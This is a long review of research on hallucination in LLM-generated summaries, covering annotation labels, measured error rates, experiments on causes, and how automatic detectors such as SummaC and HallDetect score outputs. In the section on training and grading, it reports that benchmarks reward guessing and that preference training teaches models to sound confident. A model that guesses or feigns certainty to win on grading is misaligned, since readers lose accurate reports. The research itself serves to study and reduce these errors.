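Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that "benign" and "questionable" are too vague to apply consistently. One FaithBench passage described a day of golf with five holes-in-one, which equalled a record. A model credited the record to Camilo Villegas alone, who had made two of the five. One of the four annotators called this benign and two called it questionable, although it is a plain misreading.

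Ding and colleagues replaced both labels with narrower ones. A sentence is "out-dependent" if the source supports it only when combined with outside knowledge. If an article says that Jack Nicklaus has collected six green jackets, a summary saying that he won the Masters Tournament six times is out-dependent, because the reader must know that a green jacket stands for a Masters win. Annotators who chose this label had to link to a reliable web page. Another label, "ambiguous", covers sentences whose verdict depends on how one reads the wording.

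One study reused passages from FaithBench, removed the shortest ones, and added summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two graduate students then labelled 2,044 sentences. The source supported 74% of them, 15% were fabricated or contradicted the source, and 9% were out-dependent.

GPT-5 had an error in 6% of its sentences, and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. Across the whole dataset, nearly all sentences in those two categories were out-dependent. A strict checker could therefore flag more than three times as many of GPT-5's sentences as one that allows true additions. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had errors in 32% of its sentences.

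Ding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest error rate, at 3% of sentences, whereas FaithBench had earlier found unwanted content in 49% of the model's summaries. Counting sentences instead of summaries can't explain all of the difference, because the summaries averaged about five sentences, so errors in 3% of sentences could affect at most about 15% of summaries. Ding and colleagues also used fewer passages and moved some disputed additions into the new category. They had only about 30 summaries per model on average, so the 3% represents a handful of sentences.

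### Conversations, bug reports and novels

Conversations are harder to summarise accurately than news articles because the summariser must also keep track of who said what and in which order. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 192 summaries that Llama-3.3-70B wrote of chats between people and an AI assistant, and found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries.

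That figure covers a wide range of errors, including swapped turns, wrongly linked details and "extrinsic context", such as a definition or a reason that nobody in the conversation gave. For example, a summary might add that a user who asked for a steak recipe was probably hungry. Each type of error usually affected one sentence, so many of these summaries were mostly accurate. Both kinds of extrinsic addition tended to occur at the end, as Condrey also found for simplified abstracts.

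The rate leaves out one subtle kind of addition, in which the summary states as fact something that a speaker only said. For example, if the assistant says it is looking up a recipe, a summary sentence such as "the assistant began looking up a recipe" goes beyond what the conversation shows. Such sentences appeared in 20.8% of the summaries. Ramnath and colleagues think they are acceptable in summaries of casual chat, but not in a summary of a call between a bank and its customer.

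An invented detail in a bug report summary can send a developer looking for a fault that does not exist. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 reports from Mozilla projects under three headings: the steps to reproduce the bug, what happened, and what should have happened. The prompt told the model not to invent anything and to write "Not specified" where the report lacked the information. Three of the researchers labelled the results, with an agreement of 0.85, and found that 47.9% were incomplete and 12.3% contained fabricated content.

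The paper's abstract presents these percentages as shares of summaries, while its main text refers to segments of summaries. The arithmetic supports the main text, because neither percentage is possible for 80 or 160 summaries but both fit 480 segments, the number that 80 reports, three headings and the study's two length limits would produce. If the percentages do refer to segments, the share of whole summaries with a fabrication could be between 12% and 37%, depending on how the fabrications were distributed. The researchers then built a larger collection by deliberately inserting errors, so its error rate does not measure how often models make them.

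The same is true of *LongNovel* (2026), a collection for testing detectors on summaries of long fiction. Its sources are stretches of 29 Chinese novels and of English books, from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Checking a summary against a source of that length is slow, and the evidence may be spread over several chapters. The collection has eight types of error:

- wrong entities, numbers or relations between characters
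- reversed logic
- wrong events, times or causes
- events that never happen in the book

Only the last clearly describes material from nowhere, and the others mostly alter what the book contains.

Half of the 600 test summaries in LongNovel contain hallucinations by design. Some are models' own mistakes, which other models identified, and the rest are errors that models inserted into human-written summaries. Two annotators checked 204 of the test summaries and agreed very well on which were hallucinated (0.902). However, they could compare each faulty summary with a sound one, which is much easier than judging a summary alone. LongNovel is still difficult for detectors and is useful for comparing them, but it can't be used to estimate how often models invent parts of a plot.

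### Findings that become too broad

Summaries of research can go beyond their source without adding new facts. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for three ways of widening a conclusion. The first is changing the past tense to the present. The second is omitting the numbers or the group studied, which turns a result about some participants into a general statement such as "parental warmth is protective". The third is turning a finding into advice, so that "patients benefit from this therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend it".

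Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries did, and the number rose to 80 when the prompt asked it to avoid inaccuracies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo also generalised more often when asked for accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B was among the worst models, while summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalised.

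The study also compared models' summaries of 100 full articles with the summaries experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

These rates measure how often summaries broadened claims, but broader claims are not always false. The researchers did not check whether the evidence justified them. A drug that reduced pain in a large, well-run trial may well reduce pain in general, and a patient would want to know that. But a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell whether the scientists or the model drew the broader conclusion. A detector that looks for new names, numbers or events would also miss the change.

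### Whether people do better

Human summaries are a natural standard for these rates, but two studies from June 2026 disagree about how good they are. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers compare human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The material ranged from Chinese novels to European Union law. The workers preferred the human summary to any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They also rated human summaries as more faithful, but GPT's and Claude's as more coherent.

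*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) reports that human summaries scored 77 to 85 out of 100 for faithfulness, depending on the kind of conversation, and that overall they scored below even the weakest small model. Its annotators could consult several language models about difficult cases, which may have favoured the models' way of summarising. The quality of the human summaries probably affected the result more. Both studies took human summaries from existing collections, where the writers may have worked under quite different instructions. Whether models appear better or worse than people therefore depends on which people wrote the summaries.

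### Is a true addition an error?

Pagnoni and colleagues hold that a summary should contain only what a reader could deduce from the source. This rule makes sense because people often read a summary to find out what a document says, and even a true addition misrepresents the document. If a customer gives a bank the wrong date during a call, the record should keep the wrong date. The strict rule also takes less work to apply, because a checker needs only the source, while Ding and colleagues' annotators had to search the web.

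Allowing outside knowledge also gives a model more ways to make mistakes. One FaithBench passage described the drummer of Rage Against the Machine and a German metal band called Rage. Mistral 7B confused the two bands and used correct information about the American one to dispute the passage's accurate description of Rage as German.

Cao and colleagues argue for allowing true additions because they can help readers understand a summary. A reader unfamiliar with Mr Juncker, for example, learns more from BART's version than from a strictly faithful one. Maynez and colleagues agree, even though most of the additions they found were false.

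Liu and colleagues add that the strict rule is unfair to human writers because, they say, people usually add context on purpose, while models more often make things up. Their evidence for this is fairly thin. When they checked summaries against the source alone, people scored below the average model on only one of five collections, the one that paired research papers with news articles for the public. People scored higher again when the check used outside knowledge, but that check relied on web searches, which might have found the published human summaries. Cao and colleagues' results also show that models can add plenty of true context.

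The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of summary in mind. The minutes of a meeting should not explain what a speaker failed to explain, but a news summary for the public often should. Annotators can serve both purposes by labelling true additions separately, as FaithBench does, so that users can include or exclude them. This lowers agreement between annotators, because they must also decide what is true and what a reader would welcome. The second judgement can be generous. Under FaithBench's guide, if the source says "I ate a lot for lunch" and the summary adds that overeating causes obesity, the addition is benign.

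## Experiments on why models add content

Annotated outputs show how often models add content, but not why. To test a cause, researchers have to change one thing, such as the training references or the method used to select each word, and see whether additions become rarer. Most of these experiments concern summaries, and many use models that are now old.

### References that say more than their sources

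A model trained on reference summaries learns to give high probability to the words they contain. If a reference includes a name that is missing from the article, training penalises the model for giving that name a low probability. Because the model can't find the name in the article, it learns to supply a likely one. Most of the journalists' summaries in XSum and up to a third of the Newsela sentence pairs contain something absent from the source.

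Cao and colleagues tested this explanation by varying how many such references a model saw in training. They called an XSum example clean if every name, place, date and number in the reference also appeared in the article, and noisy otherwise. About 50,000 examples were clean and 150,000 were noisy. They trained BART on different mixtures of the two, keeping the size of the training set fixed. With more noisy examples, a smaller share of the details in the model's summaries were true. The ROUGE score rose, probably because the test references also contain additions, which the model's own additions sometimes match. PEGASUS, another summarisation model, showed the same pattern.

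Cao and colleagues used their own classifier to decide which details were true, and the clean and noisy examples came from different articles, which may have differed in other ways. Noisy references also can't be the whole explanation, because after both models were trained on the same 50,000 clean examples, 92% of BART's details were true, compared with only 85% of PEGASUS's. Cao and colleagues suggest that PEGASUS's much larger pretraining collection may explain the difference.

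If noisy references cause additions, removing them should reduce additions, but the results vary by dataset. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) describes two filters for references that name something absent from the source. Dropping only the sentence containing the unsupported name cut hallucinations by 26.8% on CNN/DM news summaries. On XSum, where each reference is a single sentence, dropping the whole example worked better, but it cut hallucinations by only 3.3%. On MedEasi, a medical simplification dataset, neither filter clearly beat existing methods.

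Loss truncation is a less direct filter that skips the training examples the model finds hardest to predict. When Cao and colleagues used it to drop 70% of the XSum data, the share of details absent from the source fell only from 42.0% to 40.6%. Filtering also throws away useful material, and *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) reports that it harms performance on small or very noisy collections. The paper proposes rewriting the unsupported sentences instead. Models trained on rewritten hospital summaries were more faithful and informative than models trained on the original or filtered ones.

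The cleanest test keeps the documents the same and changes only the unsupported facts in their summaries. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients. The source for each summary was the "brief hospital course" section of the patient's record. Two medical students found 286 statements in the summaries that were unsupported or contradicted by this section. Most were probably not mistakes, because the doctors knew more about their patients than the section contained. The researchers then removed or replaced these statements by hand. They trained Llama 2 70B on either the original or the cleaned summaries, and gave GPT-4 five examples with either original or cleaned summaries in its prompt.

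| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original summaries | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned summaries | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original summaries | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned summaries | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Training Llama on cleaned reference summaries reduced its hallucinations by 40% without making it leave out more key facts. In one case, the model trained on the original summaries wrote that the patient should increase a diabetes drug to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose the source did not give. The model trained on the cleaned summaries wrote only that the patient should see a doctor about the diabetes medication.

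Each average covers just 20 summaries, which varied a lot, so chance could account for part of the difference. Both annotators independently marked only 59% of the errors they eventually agreed on. The experiment also had no untuned Llama for comparison, so it can't show whether training on the original summaries made the model worse.

### Knowledge stored in the model

A model also learns facts from its training data, and these can compete with the source. It predicts the next word by combining information from the source with what usually follows in similar text. Researchers can estimate the influence of training by hiding the source and having the model predict the same word again. Let p(with) be the word's probability when the model has the source, and p(without) its probability when the model has only the instruction and the output so far. If the two are about equal, the source contributed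 little to the prediction of that word.

van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, suspected that models fall back on common words when they are unsure. Using the human labels for 500 XSum articles, they measured a model's uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many next words seem possible. For BART, entropy averaged 3.12 at the first token of a hallucination and 2.39 at supported tokens. They therefore changed the rule for choosing words, but only where entropy exceeds a threshold. There, each word's score becomes

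log p(with) − λ log p(without)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ at 1, this is the pointwise mutual information between the word and the source, which measures how much more likely the source makes the word.

The gains were small. One factuality score rose from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART and from 0.155 to 0.167 for an older model, while another score fell for both models. The correction also can't prevent confident mistakes, because it applies only when the model is uncertain.

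Context-aware decoding applies a similar correction at every word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, replace p(with) by

p(with) × (p(with) / p(without))^α

and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With α at 0 nothing changes, and a larger α gives the source more weight. They used 0.5 for summaries.

Suppose a source wrongly says that the kidneys make urea, and the model has written "Urea is made in the". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only two words can follow. The probabilities are invented.

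| Next word | p(with) | p(without) | Adjusted value, α = 0.5 | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| liver | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.64 × √(0.64/0.96) = 0.52 | 0.33 |
| kidneys | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.36 × √(0.36/0.04) = 1.08 | 0.67 |

Ordinary decoding would favour "liver", because the model's stored knowledge outweighs the source. The adjustment favours "kidneys", because the source makes that word nine times as likely as it would otherwise be. The output then matches the source but is factually wrong. The same adjustment would make it harder for a model to add a correct definition, since the words of a definition come mostly from stored knowledge.

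Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on news summaries with eight models, and all eight improved on automatic measures of factual consistency. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DM and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. One XSum article was an obituary of the Irish actor Mick Lally. With ordinary decoding, the model renamed him Pat, called him a "Westminister actor" and wrote that he had died "aged 82", none of which came from the article. With context-aware decoding, it described him by naming two of the television series mentioned in the article.

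These improvements don't prove that memory caused the original additions, because any method that keeps the output closer to the source should reduce additions, whatever their cause. A more direct test replaces the answer to a question in the document with a random name, so that a model relying on the document and a model relying on memory give different answers. LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer to only 9.6% of these questions, compared with 23.8% when the documents were unaltered. Context-aware decoding raised the 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained to follow instructions, already scored 73.0% on the altered documents, and context-aware decoding added only four points. Current models also have this kind of training, so they may ignore a source less often than LLaMA did in 2023.

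Stored knowledge can also come from the summarisation training set, not only from pretraining. Cao and colleagues studied where BART got the true details it had added to XSum summaries. They trained one model on XSum and another on CNN/DM to fill in missing names, and found that many of the added details were easy for the XSum model to fill in but not for the CNN/DM model. These details appeared on average 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training examples, compared with 0.77 times in the ten most similar from CNN/DM. BART may therefore have learned from XSum both to add details and some of the details it added.

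### Signals of copying and recall inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the two influences inside the model. Some of its attention heads, the components that draw on earlier parts of the text, mainly copy. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes how to find these heads by hiding an answer in a long irrelevant text, asking the model for it and measuring how much of the answer each head copies. Other components, the feed-forward layers, store much of the model's knowledge.

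*ReDeEP* (2024) compared these components in answers based on retrieved documents. When the model knew the correct answer, the copying heads used the documents more accurately and the feed-forward layers contributed less stored knowledge than in hallucinated answers. *SEReDeEP* (2025) explains that the method scores the use of the document and the use of stored knowledge separately, then combines the two scores to predict hallucination. *InterpDetect* (2025) describes the same imbalance, in which the later layers add too much stored knowledge and attention gives the document too little weight.

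These comparisons show only that recall and hallucination occur together, and most of them involve answering questions. Changing the balance between recall and the source is a stronger test. *Resonant Context Anchoring* (2026) amplifies the source's signal inside the model and reports more faithful summaries. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) raises the scores of words that the source supports and also reports better-grounded summaries. This second method needs access to the model's internal scores, so it is hard to use on a model available only as an online service. Neither kind of signal shows whether recalled content is correct, since the definition of urea and the false claim about its colour would both look like recall.

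### Training and grading that reward guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces errors even if every training text is true, and that later training preserves them because most tests reward guessing.

The first half of the argument compares writing with a simpler task, judging whether a text is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. Any language model can act as a judge if it accepts texts to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. The judge's test consists half of valid training text and half of random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

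error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is small if the model is well calibrated. Here that means that the total probability it gives to texts above the threshold matches their share of real text.

The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction f of the false texts. The model assigns each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes one of them with probability greater than f. Suppose the judge also rejects valid texts that make up a fraction g of real text. A calibrated model writes texts below the threshold with probability about g. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and false texts account for the rest. The model therefore writes false text with probability at least f + g − |V|/|E| − δ. The judge's error rate is (f + g)/2.

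The bound is high for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because no pattern distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, so Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

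The second half of the argument is that models rarely do this because benchmarks reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

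The pretraining argument only partly applies to rewriting. A summariser has the source text and can leave out any uncertain statement. If the model can easily tell whether the source supports a statement, its error rate as a judge is low and the bound is weak. There are also many valid ways to rewrite a text, so |V|/|E| may not be negligible. The theory also doesn't count an added definition as an error if it is correct. The argument better explains why an addition is false than why the model made it. For example, once a model has started to give Lally's age, it has to produce a number, and the article doesn't supply one.

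The argument about grading applies better here, although the reward is for completeness and for matching references. In Cao and colleagues' mixing experiment, ROUGE scores rose as the share of true details fell, so anyone choosing a model by ROUGE would have chosen one that invented more. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues, though without an experiment on summaries, that models trained on human preferences learn to sound sure because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers.

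Model judges may have the same weakness. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) had people and a GPT-based judge rate the faithfulness of five summarisation systems, with a maximum score of 5. The judge gave every system at least 4.96, while people's ratings ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. Training a model to maximise that judge's scores would therefore do little to penalise added content.

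Cao and colleagues also changed the reward to penalise BART for each false detail. With the stronger of two penalties, the share of all details that were absent from the source fell from 42.0% to 32.8%, and the share judged true rose from 82.8% to 92.5%. BART kept adding true details at about the same rate, so a reward can discourage false additions without discouraging all additions. The classifier that judged the details also set the reward, which probably makes the result look better than it is, but a separate faithfulness score also rose. ROUGE fell by two points.

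### Requests that invite additions

Asking a model to explain something to a beginner can require content that the source may not contain, and examples in the prompt can also lead the model to add content. In Hegselmann and colleagues' test, GPT-4 made 0.70 errors per summary when its prompt included five original summaries written by doctors, and 0.45 when it had no examples. Its summaries were slightly shorter with the examples, so extra length can't explain the difference. But with 20 summaries per condition, the difference is only five errors.

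There is less evidence about length and reading level. In the human-written references that Devaraj and colleagues examined, sentences with more serious insertions differed more from their sources. On a scale where 0 means identical texts, the average difference in Newsela was 0.41 for sentences without an insertion, 0.51 at level 1 and 0.54 at level 2. This is only a correlation, and adding a phrase automatically increases the difference. The study by Anschütz and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test of reading level, and in it GPT-4 added the most to the hardest versions. If that holds more widely, asking for simpler text changes what a model adds more than how much it adds.

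A model given only part of a document may fill the gaps or miss a condition. Yuan and Zhang had GPT-4.1 divide texts into chunks, summarise each chunk and combine the summaries. One text on cutting vegetables recommended pieces two to three inches long for cooking and allowed slightly longer ones for eating raw. The combined summary recommended two to three inches for all pieces. When GPT-4.1 summarised the whole text in one step, it kept the distinction. The mistake is a direct result of splitting the text, though this is only one example.

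### Extended reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This could help a summariser check its source, or give it more chances to infer things the source doesn't say. Yuan and Zhang found signs of both. GPT-5, which reasons internally, produced more faithful summaries than GPT-4.1 did with any of eight prompting strategies. But when they raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, two automatic faithfulness scores fell, and the summaries did not get closer to the reference summaries.

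A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such trend when Yuan and Zhang gave it a reasoning budget of 0, 256 or 1,024 tokens. For scientific papers, one faithfulness score, AlignScore, rose from 0.88 to 0.98 and then fell to 0.75 as the budget increased. The other, SummaC, was highest at the largest budget. Each result came from about 100 documents, and people did not check the summaries at different levels of effort. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more reasoning always improves a summary, but it does not show that more reasoning causes additions.

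Results from other tasks suggest that the effect of extended reasoning depends on what the model is reasoning about. *HalluWorld* (2026) compared the same models with and without it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to report what the supplied text said, reasoning reduced its errors from 2.8% to 1.1%. When it had to work out what would happen next, reasoning raised its errors from 19.7% to 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. Restating a source resembles the first task, while explaining the causes or consequences of what it describes is closer to the second. Reasoning might therefore make a plain summary more faithful and an explanatory one less so, although *HalluWorld* did not test either kind of summary.

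Comparing reasoning models with other models is less informative, because they also differ in their training. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models were more likely to hallucinate about terms that don't exist, but a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), points to training as a possible explanation, citing evidence that combining training on worked examples with reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while either alone tends to increase it. Mistakes in the reasoning also don't always reach the final answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) tested small reasoning models on questions about a given text and found more unsupported content in their reasoning than in their final answers.

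### One model trained and prompted in several ways

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (May 2026) reports an experiment that bears on several of these causes. It used Hegselmann and colleagues' task and labels with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included an untuned version of the model, which their study lacked. Clinicians counted the errors in each summary without knowing which version had written it.

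| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported statements | Contradictions of the source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on doctors' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Untuned, revising its own draft | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Untuned, revising with a detector's help | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training guided by a detector | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Fine-tuning on the doctors' summaries nearly doubled the number of errors. Unsupported medical conditions rose from 8 to 15, procedures from 2 to 11 and medications from 1 to 8, while contradictions hardly changed. The explanation based on references predicts this increase in added facts without a similar increase in misreadings. The clinicians also rated the fine-tuned model's summaries as more fluent (4.53 out of 5, compared with 4.05), so a reader who judged by style would have preferred the less accurate version.

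The experiment did not include fine-tuning on cleaned summaries for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of unsupported facts from other effects of fine-tuning. For example, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that teaching a model new facts may make it hallucinate about facts it already knew. Hegselmann and colleagues made the comparison with an older Llama, and both experiments together make a strong case that references can teach a model to add content.

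Preference training changes what the model is rewarded for. A detector marked suspect passages in the model's drafts, and the model revised them. Further training then taught it to prefer the revised versions. This reduced total errors by 48% compared with the untuned model and by 74% compared with the fine-tuned one. A drop in unsupported statements, from 21 to 7, accounted for the whole improvement over the untuned model. The result supports the view that models add less when training stops rewarding additions, but it doesn't show that a poor reward caused the untuned model's errors.

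The best results came from MedCat, which flags medical terms that appear in the summary but not in the source. It is surprising that it helped so much, because it had scored an F1 of only 5.8 out of 100 when Hegselmann and colleagues tested it on generated summaries. Perhaps even its false alarms taught the model to stay close to the source's terms. If so, the model may also have learned to avoid helpful explanations. This wouldn't show up in the error counts, because the annotators allowed general medical knowledge and did not count how much of it each summary contained.

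For self-revision, the prompt told the model not to invent anything, but also to add important information that its draft had missed. Contradictions fell from 8 to 2, while unsupported statements rose from 21 to 29. When a detector had marked the suspect passages, nearly the same instructions produced only 17 unsupported statements, so the model apparently needed help to find its own additions.

The clinicians' ratings are consistent with a test of only 20 summaries per version, and the main results are for whichever detector worked best for each method. Preference training also cut the errors of a smaller Llama model from 26 to 13, but those of Gemma 3 4B only from 15 to 13. GPT-5 made 36 errors without fine-tuning or examples, more than the untuned Llama, although the clinicians rated its summaries as more relevant. GPT-5's prompt contained none of the doctors' summaries, so they can't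 have caused those errors.

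## How automatic detectors work and how well they do

Researchers have built several kinds of automatic detector, which are easiest to compare on the same text. Suppose the source is "Healthy kidneys filter urea from the blood and excrete it in the urine. When the kidneys fail, urea builds up in the blood." The output is "Healthy kidneys take urea out of the blood, and it leaves the body in the urine. The body makes urea when it breaks down protein."

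The last sentence, a true and helpful elaboration, is the only added fact. (The detectors' scores for this example are invented.)

### One added fact in five kinds of detector

An entailment classifier estimates how likely one text is to support another. SummaC applies this classifier to each source sentence paired with each output sentence.

| | Output sentence 1 | Output sentence 2 (added) |
|---|---|---|
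| Source sentence 1 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The simplest version of SummaC keeps the best score for each output sentence and averages these scores, which gives 0.50 here. The average is low because half of the output is new. If the output had nine sentences scoring 0.96 each, plus the same added sentence, the average would be 0.87 and the addition would be easy to miss.

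FactCC and MiniCheck are also entailment classifiers, but they were trained on different errors. A program generated FactCC's errors by corrupting correct sentences, for example by swapping names or inserting "not", while GPT-4 wrote MiniCheck's faulty examples. Both classifiers should give the added sentence a low score if they work as intended.

Detectors such as QAGS and FEQA use question answering instead. They pick a phrase from the output, such as "protein", and generate a question that it answers, such as "What does the body break down when it makes urea?" A second program looks for the answer in the source. If it finds nothing or returns a different word, such as "blood", the mismatch lowers the score. This method can miss a contradiction if the question doesn't test the part that is wrong. If the output said that healthy kidneys leave urea in the blood, the question "What do healthy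 kidneys leave in the blood?" might still get the answer "urea" from the source.

A third approach splits the output into atomic claims, which contain one fact each, and checks them separately. The example has three claims: healthy kidneys take urea out of the blood, urea leaves the body in the urine, and the body makes urea when it breaks down protein. FActScore, a well-known method, reports the share of claims that a reference text supports. The share is two thirds if the reference is the source, which supports two of the three claims. FActScore normally uses an outside reference such as Wikipedia, which would probably support all three. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* adapts the method to check claims against the source and adds a step to merge duplicate findings, because one error can appear in several claims.

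A language model can also judge the output when prompted with the source, the output and a set of instructions. Its verdict depends heavily on the instructions. *PRISM* (2026) tells its judge to be a "strict hallucination auditor" of simplifications and to count new or unsupported claims, so the example would have a hallucination rate of one claim in three. *ReLay* (2026) uses one model to label each claim as a "simplification" or an "expansion", then another to check whether the source supports the simplifications. The protein claim would be an expansion, which is not automatically an error. But *ReLay*'s definition of expansion also covers interpretation and stronger wording, so an exaggerated finding would get the same label as a helpful definition.

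The fifth kind, a probe, examines a language model's hidden states, which are the large sets of numbers that represent a text at each layer of the model. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) gives a model a question and an answer, summarises the hidden states with statistics such as their size, spread and share of near-zero values, and trains classifiers on answers already labelled as correct or hallucinated. The best AUROC was 0.986 on English questions, but the tests did not include summaries. In one of the two datasets, the correct answers came from the original collection and the wrong ones from a small language model, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise that model's writing. A probe trained this way might well pass the protein sentence because it is true, even if the source does not support it.

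### HallDetect

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a system that combines claim splitting with entailment. HallDetect is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card and works in four steps.

1. A language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters copies up to ten claims from the output. The prompt forbids it to correct them, because a corrected claim would hide the error.
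2. A program divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, which gives at most 31 overlapping passages.
3. An entailment classifier compares each claim with every passage and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports it, contradicts it or does neither.
4. The system scores each claim and combines the scores.

The chunks differ in size because the evidence for a claim may be spread over a whole section, while a single sentence may contradict it. Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with a news report about a new transit plan and a summary that wrongly says the mayor opposed it. A classifier that read the whole article at once could miss the error because most of the text describes the plan's approval. The sentence in which the mayor praises the plan directly contradicts the summary.

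A claim's score is

highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

where the two probabilities can come from different passages. For an output with n claims, the final score is

1 − (score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₙ)^(1/n)

If any claim scores zero or less, the final score is 1. HallDetect flags an output that scores 0.5 or more, so one confident contradiction is enough to flag it.

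| Claim | Highest support | Highest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys take urea out of the blood | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Urea leaves the body in the urine | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| The body makes urea when it breaks down protein | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The final score here is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02)^(1/3), or 0.74, so HallDetect flags the output. With nine well-supported claims instead of two, an output with the same addition would score 0.35 and pass. But if the addition's probability of contradiction were 0.06 instead of 0.03, the addition's own score would be −0.01, and HallDetect would flag the output however long it was. Whether HallDetect flags an output with a harmless addition can therefore depend on a tiny difference between two small probabilities.

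Oukelmoun and colleagues say that HallDetect targets contradictions and lacks the knowledge to verify claims absent from the source, but it can penalise such claims as heavily as contradictions. Their example transit summary also mentions underground parking, which the article neither confirms nor denies. That claim scores −0.15, which is enough on its own to give the summary the maximum score. Because HallDetect extracts at most ten claims, it may never reach the end of a long output, where other studies have found that additions are most common.

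The table shows HallDetect's results on four collections. The ranges cover the three language models that extracted the claims.

| Collection | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS, news summaries | 0.58–0.64 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.73–0.77 |
| FalseSum, summaries with inserted errors | 0.53–0.62 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.68–0.73 |
| PubMedQA, answers to biomedical questions | 0.31–0.51 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.46–0.67 |
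| TofuEval, dialogue summaries | 0.21–0.22 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.33–0.36 |

HallDetect misses few hallucinations but raises many false alarms. On TofuEval, almost four in five of the summaries it flagged contained no hallucinations. On the news summaries, it did better than a detector that flagged everything would. Such a detector would have an F1 of at most about 0.70, because the precision and recall of another detector in the comparison imply that at most about 54% of the news summaries contained hallucinations.

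When the same entailment classifier compared whole news articles with whole summaries, its precision was 0.83 but its recall was only 0.52. Splitting the texts found many more errors, although the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from splitting the summary and how much from splitting the article. The small language models did worse as judges themselves, with F1 scores between 0.32 and 0.59. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, its closest rival, or with large commercial models. They also warn that pronouns cause false contradictions, because a passage may contain "she" without the sentence that names her.

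### Scores against human labels

F1 depends on how many of the test outputs are faulty, so many comparisons instead use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty outputs that a detector flags and the share of sound outputs that it passes. A detector that flags everything catches 100% of the faulty outputs and passes 0% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. In the 2025 CLEF contest, flagging everything had an F1 of 0.95.

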